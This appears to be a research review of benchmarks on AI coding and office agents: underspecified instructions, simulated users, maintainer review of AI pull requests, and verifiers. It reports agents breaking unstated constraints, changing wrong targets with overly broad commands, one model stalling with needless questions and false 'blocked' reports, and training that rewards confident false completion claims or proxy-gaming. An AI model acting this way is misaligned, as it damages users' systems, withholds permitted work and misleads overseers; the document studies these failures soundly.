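A real-life source is one of METR's sixteen messiness factors, but tasks from real sources are not always harder. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026) built 240 tasks that test how well an agent works in a small team. They drew 94 from real records, such as aviation accident reports and clinical cases, and adapted the other 146 from existing benchmarks and datasets. The adapted tasks were harder by 10.4 percentage points on average (uncertainty range 6.2 to 14.4), and the tasks drawn from accident reports were the easiest of all.

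The subject matter probably explains part of this. The adapted tasks include nearly all the negotiations, in which even the best models rarely held out for the best deal. But most of the messiness in the real records had also been removed by the time an agent saw them. An accident that took investigators months to understand, for example, became a short scene with a known answer. Every task, whatever its source, had an outcome that code could check and a conversation of three to eight rounds. A model's score included only tasks it could solve alone when given all the facts.

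The same benchmark provides better evidence that complications cause failures, because it changes the circumstances but not the underlying task. Each agent worked first in a team where nothing went wrong, and then in one where a scripted teammate caused a problem, for example by withholding a key fact or pushing for an unsafe shortcut. All 18 models did worse in the second team, by 20 to 47 percentage points. In a smaller experiment, Wu and colleagues tested whether agents would deal with a need nobody had asked them to handle, such as an urgent order belonging to a colleague on leave. Three leading models did so in 92% of runs on a quiet day, but in 72% on a busy day, when they had their own work to do and routine messages were arriving.

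## Underspecified goals

Wu, Pappu and colleagues kept the task the same and changed what the teammates did. Other researchers have varied the instructions instead. They write a task out in full, remove one piece of information, and see how agents' behaviour changes. The effect depends heavily on which piece they remove.

### Gaps, hard goals and free choices

An instruction is underspecified when it leaves open something that affects which result would be right. *AM-Bench* sorts these gaps by whether they concern the goal, the context, or a constraint. The goal is the result the requester wants, including what to deliver and when the work counts as finished. The context is what the agent needs to know to produce that result, such as which files to use and where to send the output. A constraint limits how the agent may work, for example by putting some files off limits or requiring approval.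 Any of these can be missing, or ambiguous enough to have several reasonable readings.

A clear goal can still be very hard to reach. One METR task, for example, is to make a program run thirty times faster, and more detail about what the requester wants would not make it easier.

Instructions can leave a detail open and still be complete. Someone who asks for a chart of monthly sales, for example, probably doesn't care which shade of blue the bars are. One test is to imagine showing the requester two finished versions that differ only in the unspecified detail. If she would accept either, the agent is free to choose, but if she would send one back, her instructions left something out.

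Suppose someone asks an agent for the tallest building in the world in 1972. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, call a question underspecified when it has no single interpretation without more context, and on a strict reading this one qualifies. The North Tower of the World Trade Center in New York was already taller than the Empire State Building, but construction did not finish until 1972. Someone who counts only finished buildings might name the Empire State Building for part of that year, and someone who counts any free-standing structure would choose a television tower in Moscow. But almost everyone who asks wants the North Tower and would reject the other answers, so the ambiguity hardly matters in practice unless the person is compiling a table of completed buildings.

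The question in Huang and colleagues' title is badly underspecified, because the answer depends on the championship, the year and the meaning of "richest". It comes from a standard test set. The expected answer concerned the English Premier League, although "the Championship" is the name of England's second division. Huang and colleagues used a language model to classify the questions in four such sets, and judged 16% to 53% of them to be underspecified. These figures are rough, since the classifier agreed with experts only 77% of the time.

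The manager's request to convert the customer records has all three kinds of gap. She didn't say what to do with closed accounts (a missing part of the goal), which of the two exports to use (ambiguous context), or that the old file must stay in place for the nightly job (a missing constraint). She also didn't name the conversion script, but the agent can choose any name. She could easily say which accounts she wants, but she may never have heard of the nightly job.

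### Removing one piece at a time

*AM-Bench*, from October 2026, measures the effect of each gap separately. It has 48 tasks, 28 adapted from Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 20 from Harness-Bench, including filtering bank transactions, scheduling meetings and setting directory permissions. Each task has a complete version and six incomplete ones. In one task, the complete instructions are to count the lines in a file and submit the number. The version with an ambiguous goal has a request for "a suitable summary" of the file instead, and the version with a missing goal gives only the file's location.

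The researchers ran five models in four harnesses, three times on every version, for 20,160 runs in total. The models were two from DeepSeek, two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and GLM-5.3. A run succeeded only if the agent finished the intended task and obeyed the intended constraints, including any that were no longer in the instructions.

| Instructions | Finished the task | Obeyed the constraints | Succeeded | Tokens used |
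|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | 107,000 |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 127,000 |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 120,000 |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 181,000 |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 166,000 |
| Ambiguous constraint | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 126,000 |
| Missing constraint | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 138,000 |

Unclear goals reduced task completion the most. Agents finished an average of only 20% of these tasks when the goal was ambiguous or missing, 57 percentage points less than with complete instructions. Some of that drop was inevitable because agents that asked what to do got no reply.

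Unclear context increased token use the most. Agents used about 60% more tokens than with complete instructions, probably because they spent time finding and comparing possible sources, and they still succeeded in only 24% of runs.

Unclear constraints barely changed how many tasks agents completed, but the agents broke the intended constraints in about three quarters of these runs. When a constraint was missing, agents completed slightly more tasks than with complete instructions, but they broke the intended constraints in every run they completed.

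The zero in the table probably makes agents look more careless than they are. In the scheduling task, the complete version forbids the agent from opening protected profiles, and the tool that opens them carries a warning that they are private and not needed. The missing-constraint version drops both the rule and the warning, and tells the agent to use any readiness or validation material that seems useful. A conscientious human assistant might well open the profile too. The ambiguous version is a somewhat fairer test because it still forbids material that is clearly secret, but it also presents the restricted tools as part of submitting the work. Agents broke the constraints in 53% of the ambiguous runs.

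Agents also asked questions far more often when a goal was missing (32% of runs) than when a constraint was unclear (5% or 6%). To estimate how much answers would have helped, the researchers replaced the result of each run that contained a question with the same agent's average on the complete version of the task. This raised the success rate from 12.5% to 36.6% for missing goals, but only from zero to 3.2% for missing constraints. An agent without a goal soon gets stuck and has a reason to ask, but it can finish a run without knowing about a constraint.

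The ranking of agents changed too. The two GPT-5.6 models had the highest success rates with complete instructions but the lowest averages across the incomplete versions. DeepSeek V4 Pro was last with complete instructions and first when the goal was missing. Crediting agents for their questions, as in the estimate above, did not change the average ranking.

The effect of a harness depended on the model. NanoBot had the lowest average of the four harnesses on incomplete instructions, yet GLM-5.3 in NanoBot had the highest score of all 20 combinations, at 31%. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 5% in the same harness. Switching from the OpenClaw harness to NullClaw raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's success rate by 8.6 points and lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's by 8.1. A company that picks an agent by its score on tasks with complete instructions could therefore easily pick the wrong one for requests like the manager's.

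### Acting on the wrong target

When an instruction is vague, an agent often does less harm by failing to finish than by guessing wrong. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies what agents do to the wrong files and systems when they guess. Its benchmark, UnderSpecBench, appeared in July 2026 and covers DevOps, the work of releasing software and keeping it running. It has 69 families of tasks, such as deleting old branches from a code repository or restarting a service. Each family is based on a documented incident, security flaw or tool behaviour.

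Every family has 32 versions of the instruction, for a total of 2,208 prompts. The versions vary in how clearly they specify the action (four levels), how clearly they specify its target (four levels), and how much harm a wrong guess could do (two levels). The clearest target descriptions name the exact target, while the vaguest use a phrase like "the old one", which fits several candidates. The files, the tools and the correct action stay the same across versions.

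Ji and colleagues compared the system before and after each run. They counted a violation if the agent changed the wrong object or did more than the task needed, for instance by using an overly broad command. Across the five combinations of model and harness, 27% to 46% of all runs contained a violation. The paper's abstract reports 55.8% to 67.8%, counting only runs in which the agent took action.

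The clarity of the target mattered most. When the instruction named the exact target and the agent acted, 68% of runs were safe successes, meaning that the agent did the right thing and nothing more. With the vaguest targets, only 9% of runs were safe successes, and the agent changed a wrong object in 75%. The clarity of the action had a smaller effect, with safe successes falling from 51% for clearly stated actions to 29% for vague ones. An agent can often work out a loosely described action if it knows exactly which branch or server the user means.

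Agents acted almost as often when a mistake would spread to a shared or live system (64.0% of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5%).

How often agents asked depended on both the model and the harness. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 38% to 45% of runs, whereas DeepSeek V4 asked in under 2% and acted in 83%. OpenAI's Codex 5.1 mini asked in 32% of runs in OpenAI's own harness but in only 11% in OpenCode's. Ji and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's harness makes asking easier by giving the model a tool for it.

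Only the wording of the instruction changed between versions, so the comparison is strong evidence about what causes mistakes. The violation rates do not predict how often companies will have accidents, because the agents ran with confirmation prompts switched off and two of the three models were small. A leading model under supervision would probably do better.

### Asking or guessing

An agent that notices a gap can ask about it or make its best guess. If $c$ is the cost of a question, $p$ the chance that the guess is right, and $L$ the cost of a wrong guess, asking is cheaper when

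$$c < (1-p)\,L$$

In the customer-records job, suppose that asking the manager which export is right would take ten minutes, including the agent's waiting, and that the answer would resolve the uncertainty. If the agent is 70% sure which export is right, and using the wrong one would mean three hours of repairs, guessing would lead to an average of 54 minutes of repairs (30% of 180), so the agent should ask. If the agent is instead 70% sure about a column heading that somebody could fix in five minutes, guessing would lead to an average of a minute and a half of repairs, and asking would waste the manager's time.

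The same formula gives the confidence an agent needs before it guesses, $1 - c/L$. If a question takes ten minutes and a mistake wastes three hours, the agent needs to be about 94% confident. If the mistake would destroy two weeks of work, or 80 hours, it needs to be 99.8% confident.

Asking is also less useful if the requester may not know the answer. If she can answer with probability $q$, and the agent otherwise has to guess, asking saves time on average only when $c < q(1-p)L$. With a one in ten chance that the manager knows which export people trust, the question saves an average of 5.4 minutes but takes ten. The agent would do better to compare the two files itself, or to write its result to a new file so that a wrong guess does little damage.

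In the UnderSpecBench cases where a mistake would do more harm, $L$ is higher and $p$ is about the same, so agents should ask much more often. Claude Haiku 4.5, in Anthropic's harness, asked in 47% of those cases and 42% of the less harmful ones. Its decision to ask depended mainly on whether it could see several possible targets, and much less on how harmful a mistake would be.

Agents can also misjudge $p$. An agent that is 97% sure about the export will calculate an expected loss of 5.4 minutes from guessing and go ahead, even if it is right only 70% of the time. The extreme case is a missing constraint, because an agent that doesn't know the constraint exists has no reason to feel unsure. Telling agents to ask when in doubt would do little to prevent that kind of mistake.

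### Simulated users

Many people let the agent guess and then correct it. This can turn into a "clarification spiral", according to *Position* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a paper arguing that research on coding agents neglects the people who use them. The agent starts work on a wrong assumption, the user rejects the result and explains more, and the next attempt contains a new misunderstanding. A benchmark that presents the whole task at once can't measure this, so some researchers have a language model play the user.

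In *SWE-Together*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built 109 tasks from 11,260 recorded sessions between programmers and coding agents. A simulated user opens with the original request and adds something the real user said only when the agent's work calls for it. Of the seven models tested, Claude Opus 4.8 passed most often, at 63%, and needed the fewest corrections, about 1.4 per task. MiniMax 2.7 passed 40% and needed about 2.2. Pass rates and corrections had a correlation of −0.92 across the models. Part of this correlation follows from the setup, because an agent that makes more mistakes gives the user more to correct, but the weaker agents still required more effort from their users as well as failing more often.

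*UserSWE* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tests 11 agents on 72 bug-fixing tasks in which the user describes the problem more clearly in some turns than in others. The user might begin with "The export looks off" and blame the wrong part of the program, and only later explain that the exported dates are a day early. The paper bases these shifts on 20,859 real sessions. Only 19% of the sessions in which code changed began with a clear description of the problem and a correct idea of its cause.

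Claude Fable 5.1 fixed the most bugs in one turn, 32%, while GPT-6 Astra fixed only 12.5%. By the eighth turn, GPT-6 Astra led with 82%, and Claude Fable 5.1 had 76%, a score lowered by its refusal of some tasks. The final differences are small, with GPT-6 Astra only one task ahead of the two agents tied for second place. Every agent's score rose by much more than that over the eight turns, so a score for the first attempt is a poor guide to what an agent can do with a user's help.

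Wu, Luo and colleagues also tested four of the agents with a simulated user who was always clear and right about the cause. Three did better than with the realistic user, but Kimi K3 did worse. The choice of simulated user therefore affects both the scores and the gaps between agents.

That sensitivity supports the common objection that a language model is a poor stand-in for a person. Wu, Luo and colleagues themselves cite studies in which simulated users behaved differently from real ones. But when Wu, Zhao and colleagues asked four people to identify the session with the real user in each of a series of pairs, they picked the simulated user in 46% of 312 judgements, which is close to chance.

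A simulated user can look real in a transcript and still behave differently from the person it replaces. The simulated users in *SWE-Together* conveyed only about 71% to 74% of what the original users had asked for, by the researchers' own measure. The simulated users also worked from finished sessions, in which the real user had already found out what they wanted. Real users may lose patience, overlook a mistake, or change a requirement midway. Wu, Zhao and colleagues also kept only sessions with a clear goal and a result they could check, less than 1% of the total, and they acknowledge that the benchmark includes few ambiguous or open-ended tasks. These benchmarks are therefore better evidence of how agents respond to correction than of how they handle a user who doesn't yet know what to ask for.

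### Tasks that nobody has assigned

In the most underspecified case, the agent gets no instruction and has to notice that there is something to do. *AutoBuddy* (Chen, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulated company. The agent reads an employee's email, chats, calendar and files, lists the tasks the employee still has to do, and carries them out. The researchers ran 17 models on 120 tasks and scored each task by what the agent had actually changed, giving zero for any task it didn't find.

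Average scores ranged from 0.23 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.70 for Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed to find half the tasks, which accounted for 65% of the points it lost. GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V4 Flash, the next weakest at finding tasks, lost 44% and 41% of their missing points this way. The five best models missed only three to nine of the 120 tasks and lost most of their points on tasks they had found. Across all runs, agents also wrongly identified 1,663 items as tasks. Of these, 60% were requests that somebody had already answered and 28% were requests to a colleague.

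Finding a task was a different skill from finishing it. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol found 99% of the tasks, more than any other model, but came seventh overall because it stopped to ask a question or reported that it was blocked on 41% of the tasks it worked on. Some of its questions were clearly unnecessary. On three tasks that involved summarising a list of risks, it asked for more material every time, while Claude Opus 5.5 got full marks in all nine attempts using the material already available.

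Asking a question is riskier for an agent in the simulation than in a real office, where a colleague might answer within minutes. Nobody in the simulation replies, and an agent can lose most of the task by asking. The simulation is easier than an office in another respect, because Chen and colleagues checked that every request stated the details its correct outcome depended on, such as the recipients or the document to update. Once an agent had found a task, it had much better instructions than the manager gave for the customer records.

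## Passing the tests versus producing usable work

An agent can follow clear instructions, pass every test and still produce work that the person who asked for it cannot use. Suppose the only test of the customer-records script compares its output with a correct file. A script that works only for this year's records, and that nobody but its author could understand, would pass. The colleague who has to run it again next year would have good reason to send it back. This problem exists whether or not the agent can run the test while it works.

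Software is a convenient place to measure the gap because open-source projects already have a procedure for accepting work. A contributor submits a pull request, which is a proposed change to the code, and the project's maintainers merge it, ask for revisions or reject it. Many coding benchmarks take their tasks from old pull requests. The agent gets the issue (the original report of a bug or missing feature), and the grader runs tests that the human contributor wrote for the original fix. Those tests check how the program behaves in certain cases. Maintainers also care whether other people can read the code and whether it fits the rest of the project, because they have to maintain it for years.

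### Fifteen changes, none ready to merge

In August 2025, METR's *Research Update* compared the two standards on a small scale. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues, 15 from stdlib-js, a large JavaScript library, and three from Hypothesis, a Python testing tool. Human maintainers had taken an average of 1.3 hours per issue. The issues came from METR's trial of developers' speed, in which AI tools slowed experienced developers by 20%, according to *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026). METR's researchers read every issue and judged that none required private knowledge, so gaps in the instructions probably explain little of the model's results.

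The agent passed the human-written tests in 38% of runs, give or take 19 points. That is close to what the length of the tasks predicts. METR put the model's time horizon at about an hour, and with the average slope the formula gives 44% for a task of 1.3 hours. The researchers then read 15 of the submitted changes, one per issue, and found none that a maintainer could have merged as it stood. They looked for five types of failure:

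| Type of failure | Changes that failed the tests (11) | Changes that passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests for the new code | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below the project's standard | 89% | 75% |
| Errors in formatting, style checks or data types | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality, such as wordy or fragile code | 64% | 50% |

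With only four changes in the last column, each one accounts for 25 percentage points. Still, apart from core functionality, METR saw no major difference between the two groups, and all 15 changes had at least three of the five problems. One issue was a request for a function that splits text without breaking up anything a reader sees as a single character, such as a family emoji that the computer stores as several symbols. The human contributor's 26 tests check what the function returns for different kinds of input, so a change with no documentation could pass them.

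Changes that were not mergeable still had some value. The researchers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair a change that had passed the tests, about a third of the time the whole job took a maintainer. The average repair time for all 15 changes was 42 minutes. The researchers made these rough estimates by comparing the agent's code with the human version, without involving the original contributors. Both projects have hundreds of contributors and unusually strict rules. A small company that never documents its internal scripts might have accepted some of the same code.

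### Maintainers as judges

METR's own researchers reviewed the code in that study. In March 2026, METR published a larger study that used project maintainers as reviewers. Four maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest, reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests for 95 issues in SWE-bench Verified, a well-known benchmark of 500 issues from 12 open-source projects. The pull requests came from five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.

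The maintainers reviewed the changes on GitHub, as they normally do, and METR did not tell them who or what had written each one, though they might sometimes have guessed from the style. The projects' usual automatic checks could not run on such old versions of the code, so METR told the maintainers that the changes had passed tests. It also asked them to ignore missing tests, which helped the agents, since all four of the test-passing changes in the earlier study had missing tests.

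For the main comparison, METR had maintainers review only changes that had passed the automatic grader, and counted the rest as rejected. This would understate the agents' performance if the grader often failed good work. To check this, maintainers also reviewed 31 failing changes on 27 issues. For only one of the issues would they have merged a failing change.

A low acceptance rate might reflect inconsistent or fussy reviewers more than the quality of the code, so METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had actually merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of these and rated about 85% as at least four fifths of the way to being mergeable, so many of the rejections were probably over details.

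If only 68% of work that was good enough in the past gets through, 68% is a fairer full mark than 100%. METR divides each model's acceptance rate by it. For a model whose changes the maintainers accept 34% of the time,

$$\frac{34\%}{68\%} = 50\%$$

Suppose the same model passes the automatic grader on 74% of the issues. The gap is then 40 percentage points before adjustment and 24 after. The grader's figure needs no adjustment because all the human changes pass the tests.

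Across the five models, adjusted acceptance averaged 24.2 points below the automatic score, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests, even after allowing for their strictness with human work. The adjusted gap is about as large as the drop associated with three extra messiness factors in METR's earlier analysis. The evidence here is more direct because both verdicts concern the same code, so differences between tasks cannot explain the gap.

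The gap is less certain than the standard error suggests, because METR's calculation treats the 68% as exact. With only 47 human changes, sampling error alone could put the true figure between about 55% and 81%. The two published gaps imply that the models passed the tests about 58% of the time and that the maintainers accepted about 23% of their work before adjustment. A human baseline of 55% would shrink the adjusted gap to about 16 points, and a baseline of 81% would widen it to about 30.

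The gap also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn and 23 for Sphinx to 43 for pytest. A single maintainer judged all the pytest changes, so it is unclear whether the larger gap reflects the project's standards or that reviewer's.

### Why the maintainers said no

Maintainers gave one of three main reasons for a rejection: poor code quality, damage to other parts of the program, or failure to fix the problem in the issue. The last is the most serious problem for the benchmark, because its tests are meant to catch such failures.

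The mix of reasons for rejection changed as the models improved. Acceptance hardly rose between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, but on many issues where the older model had failed the tests, the newer one drew complaints only about quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than Anthropic's models. The automatic scores alone would not have shown any of these differences.

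METR also converted the test results and the maintainers' judgments into time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about 50 minutes based on the tests and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments. The issues in SWE-bench Verified are too similar in length for precise estimates, so METR trusts only the broad finding that automatic grading makes the horizon look much longer.

These results don't show that the models were incapable of mergeable work. Each agent had one attempt, in one harness, with no reviewer comments, whereas the human changes had already been through any revisions the projects asked for. Human contributors would also do worse if they could submit only a first draft. METR thinks better prompting would probably fix many of the problems with quality and project conventions.

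Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI notes that contributors write the tests in a pull request to check one specific change, so the tests may reject a different solution that works just as well. People had screened SWE-bench Verified for this problem, which may be why METR found so little of it. On a benchmark without that screening, an automatic score could be too low for some tasks and too high for others.

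### Is the gap growing?

As with messy tasks, forecasters mainly need to know whether the gap is widening. METR fitted straight lines to the five models' scores by release date and found that adjusted acceptance was rising 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the automatic score. The standard error was 5.5 points, which is too large to rule out, at the usual 5% level, that both were rising at the same rate.

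The estimate is also fragile. When METR counted only models that led the field at release, which removes GPT-5, it fell to 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1, so the gap could be widening by 28 points a year or closing by 20. For scikit-learn alone, acceptance rose faster than the automatic score. The unadjusted figures look firmer, at 15.5 points a year with a standard error of 4.6, but the adjustment multiplies every gain in acceptance by about one and a half, so some of that difference comes from the choice of scale. With five models, four of them from one company, this is weak evidence that agents were getting better at passing tests faster than at satisfying maintainers.

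### Writing the maintainers' objections into the grader

All five of those models are now old. Having maintainers read hundreds of changes for each new model would be slow, so the developers of some newer benchmarks ask maintainers to write down in advance what they would refuse to merge. The best known of these benchmarks is probably FrontierCode, from Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin and so has an interest in how people compare such products. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. Each task took more than 40 hours of a maintainer's time.

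Maintainers separate the criteria that would block a merge from less serious ones. A change that fails any blocking criterion scores zero, and other changes receive a weighted share of the marks. Some criteria catch faults that ordinary tests miss. For example, the grader runs the agent's own tests on the original, broken program, where they should fail, because tests that pass there are not testing the fix. Other criteria limit which files the agent may touch, and a language model judges qualities such as readability.

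One FrontierCode task is to write a single function that prints all of a program's warnings and to use it everywhere in the code. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line of a long warning and sent the remaining lines straight to the error output. A user would see the same text either way, but if somebody later changed the function to write warnings to a file, only the first line of each long warning would go there. The maintainer had made this a blocker, meaning that failing it gives a score of zero. Other maintainers might have left a one-line comment and merged the change after a quick correction, so a zero on FrontierCode can mean anything from a broken program to a flaw that takes a minute to fix.

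In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on the full set and 13.4% on the hardest 50 tasks. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% on version 1.1 of the benchmark and 45.5% on a harder successor, according to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026). GPT-6 Astra scored 53.3% and 42.8% on the same two benchmarks. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 47.5% on the older version, only seven points behind Claude Opus 5.5, but 26.3% on the new one.

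Version 2.0 has 43% more blockers and puts more weight on what Cognition calls thoroughness, meaning unstated requirements that an agent should infer. For instance, if a prompt mentions a bug in one part of the program and the same bug exists in a parallel part, the agent should fix both. The new tasks also require larger changes, so the lower scores partly reflect harder programming.

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, November 2026) takes a similar approach with 100 tasks from 87 projects. The median request is only 148 words long, but the median reference solution changes 471 lines of code. Pigott reports scores of 67.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 63.7% for GPT-6 Astra, which include partial credit for incomplete work. On 80 of the tasks, no model earned full marks in all five of its runs.

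These percentages differ from acceptance rates. A FrontierCode score is lower than the share of changes without a blocker, because a mergeable change still loses marks for small faults. Pigott also selected tasks that current models found difficult, and the low scores on FrontierCode's hardest 50 are weak evidence of how models handle a routine bug fix. In another respect the scores may be too high, because a grader can check only the objections on its list, while a maintainer who reads a finished change can object to something nobody thought of beforehand.

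### What happens to real pull requests

Agents now submit many pull requests to public projects, so researchers can count how often projects accept them. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarises earlier studies, which found that popular projects accepted agents' pull requests less often than human ones. One study compared pull requests made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to those the same developers wrote themselves in the same projects. The Claude Code ones still did worse, which rules out the explanation that weaker programmers use agents more.

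However, acceptance depends heavily on who receives the work. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined agents' attempts to fix slow code. Projects that had previously merged at most 40% of agents' pull requests accepted 33% of these fixes, and projects that had merged over 90% accepted 84%. Some of that difference may come from better agents or easier tasks in the projects that merged more, but a project that doesn't want AI-written code will reject good fixes along with bad ones.

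A merge can also overstate what the agent did. For *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), researchers read each of 717 pull requests written by agents. Merged requests sometimes included human feedback or code that a reviewer had added, and some rejections had more to do with how the project worked than with the agent's code. METR measured agents' unaided first attempts, whereas these merges reflect what agents and people eventually produced together.

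The largest test with recent models shows that merge rates can be a weak measure of a model's coding ability. In June 2026, a US export control directive cut off access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for 19 days. Most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scored about 11 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark related to the one METR used. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) followed 297 of these users and compared them with 8,908 developers who had never used Fable 5. Access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged within a week by an estimated 1.4 percentage points (95% interval −1.4 to 4.3). Five ordinary model upgrades also made no clear difference.

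Hua concludes that higher benchmark scores did not lead to more finished work. But the merge rate had little room to rise, because the developers who used Fable 5 already got 93% of their pull requests merged before its release. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, the developer who opened the request also merged it in 95% of cases, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. The typical pull request was open for less than half an hour. In such cases, a merge means that the developer considered the work finished, perhaps after correcting it. It is little evidence of whether another maintainer would have accepted the code.

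Two of Hua's other results are harder to dismiss. The share merged within an hour started at about 75%, so it had room to rise, but it didn't. Newer models' changes also failed the projects' automatic checks no less often than older models' changes did. Hua suspects that developers mostly give agents tasks that the older models could already do. If so, a stronger model would have few chances to do better, and we could infer little from the results about harder tasks.

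Some projects do review agents' work before merging it. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the share of agents' pull requests with no review fell from over 50% to about 12% by February 2026, slightly below the human rate of about 14%. The study averages across projects, so a few very busy ones cannot dominate the result. About two thirds of the pull requests from Hua's Fable 5 users went to the users' own repositories, which probably explains much of the difference from this study.

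In companies, a colleague usually reviews the code, which takes up their time. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses records from about 700 firms, running to March 2026, to compare early adopters of coding agents with firms that adopted them later or not at all. Agents increased the number of pull requests by 23%, but reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of the changes needed revision. Finished tasks, which the firms count only once the code is in use, did not rise significantly in number, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%.

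## Missing verifiers and premature claims of completion

A reviewer finds faults after an agent has stopped working, so while it works, the agent relies on the checks it can run itself. On the customer-records job, it can see that its script ran and produced a file, but it can't tell from the shared folder whether the file is correct. An agent can work quite differently if it has a verifier, a procedure that checks whether a result is correct.

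### What a verifier does during the work

A verifier helps an agent find its errors. A failed test usually shows which function broke and on what input, so the agent can look there instead of rereading the whole program. A verifier also shows the agent when to stop, so it is less likely to finish too early or to keep changing something that was already right.

Checks also make it worth trying again. Suppose an agent gets a task right 20% of the time and its attempts are independent. With a check that is never wrong, its chance of finding a right answer in ten attempts is

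$$1-(1-0.2)^{10}\approx 0.89$$

Without a check, it ends up with ten results and no way to choose among them, so its chance is still 20%.

Most checks sometimes accept wrong results. Let $p$ be the chance that an attempt is right and $f$ the share of wrong results that the check accepts, and suppose it accepts every right one. If the agent keeps trying until something passes, the chance that the accepted result is right is

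$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)f}$$

With $p$ at 20% and $f$ at 10%, this is 71%. On a harder task, where only 2% of attempts are right, the agent using the same check ends up with a right result only 17% of the time, because there are far more wrong attempts that could pass by mistake. A test suite that is good enough for easy tasks can therefore accept mostly wrong results on hard ones.

### How training favours checkable tasks

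Agents may also be better at checkable tasks because companies can train them on such tasks more easily. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts the same task several times and a grader scores each attempt. The training procedure then adjusts the model to make the choices in the better attempts more likely. In a simple version, attempt $i$ gets the weight

$$A_i = r_i - \bar{r}$$

where $r_i$ is its score and $\bar{r}$ is the average score of all the attempts at that task. If two of eight attempts pass a test, the average is 0.25. The two that passed get a weight of 0.75, and the model becomes more likely to do what it did there. The six that failed get −0.25, and the model becomes less likely to repeat them. Over many tasks, the model picks up methods that tend to pass, including habits such as running the tests and reading the error messages.

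This works only if the scores separate good attempts from bad ones. If every attempt gets the same score, all the weights are zero and the model learns nothing. A test suite can score thousands of attempts quickly and consistently, while an expert may need days to judge one research paper, and another expert may disagree. Companies can therefore do far more of this training where an automatic check exists. The survey *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists such verifiable rewards among the training data for models that reason at length before answering.

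Training can also fail to improve behavior that the grader doesn't measure. If the score depends only on the tests, the model isn't rewarded for making its closing message accurate. If the grader also scores the message but cannot see the work, a confident claim of completion might even score higher than an honest admission that the work is incomplete.

It is hard to tell how much of agents' uneven ability this explains, since companies publish little about their training. If Greenblatt's impression is right, it explains less than whether agents have a way to check their work as they do it.

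### Exact, partial, costly and missing checks

An exact check, such as a proof checker, accepts right results and rejects wrong ones.

A partial proxy measures something that usually accompanies a good result. Most test suites are partial proxies, which is why maintainers rejected about half of the changes that passed them. The harder an agent works to satisfy a proxy, the more likely it is to find a way of passing that doesn't help the person who wanted the work.

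Other checks are accurate but too expensive to repeat, or can be run only a few times. To find out whether a new training method helps, an agent may have to train a model for hours on costly chips. It can't try everything, so it needs good judgement about which ideas to test.

There is no general way to check for some faults. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) studies programs that break implicit rules about how they should work. Automated tools detect crashes, but an online shop that accepts the same voucher twice keeps running normally. The researchers tried four ways of finding such bugs with language models, and the simplest ones worked best.

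One job can combine several of these situations. A program can check whether every row of the new customer file has the right format, but not whether the closed accounts belong in it. An agent with only the format check could easily conclude from a pass that the whole job is done.

### A proof still needs the right property

Even an exact check covers only what someone specified. In October 2026, Anthropic and the start-up Theorem had Claude prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) notes that such work used to take experts years and that Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

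The project started from existing fuzz tests, which are small programs that feed a library unusual or random inputs to see whether it crashes. A proof covers all inputs up to some limit, not just the many that a fuzz test tries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs establish that, for inputs under 64 megabytes on a modelled RISC-V processor with Linux, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). A proof checker can check a proof of that length, which nobody would read in full.

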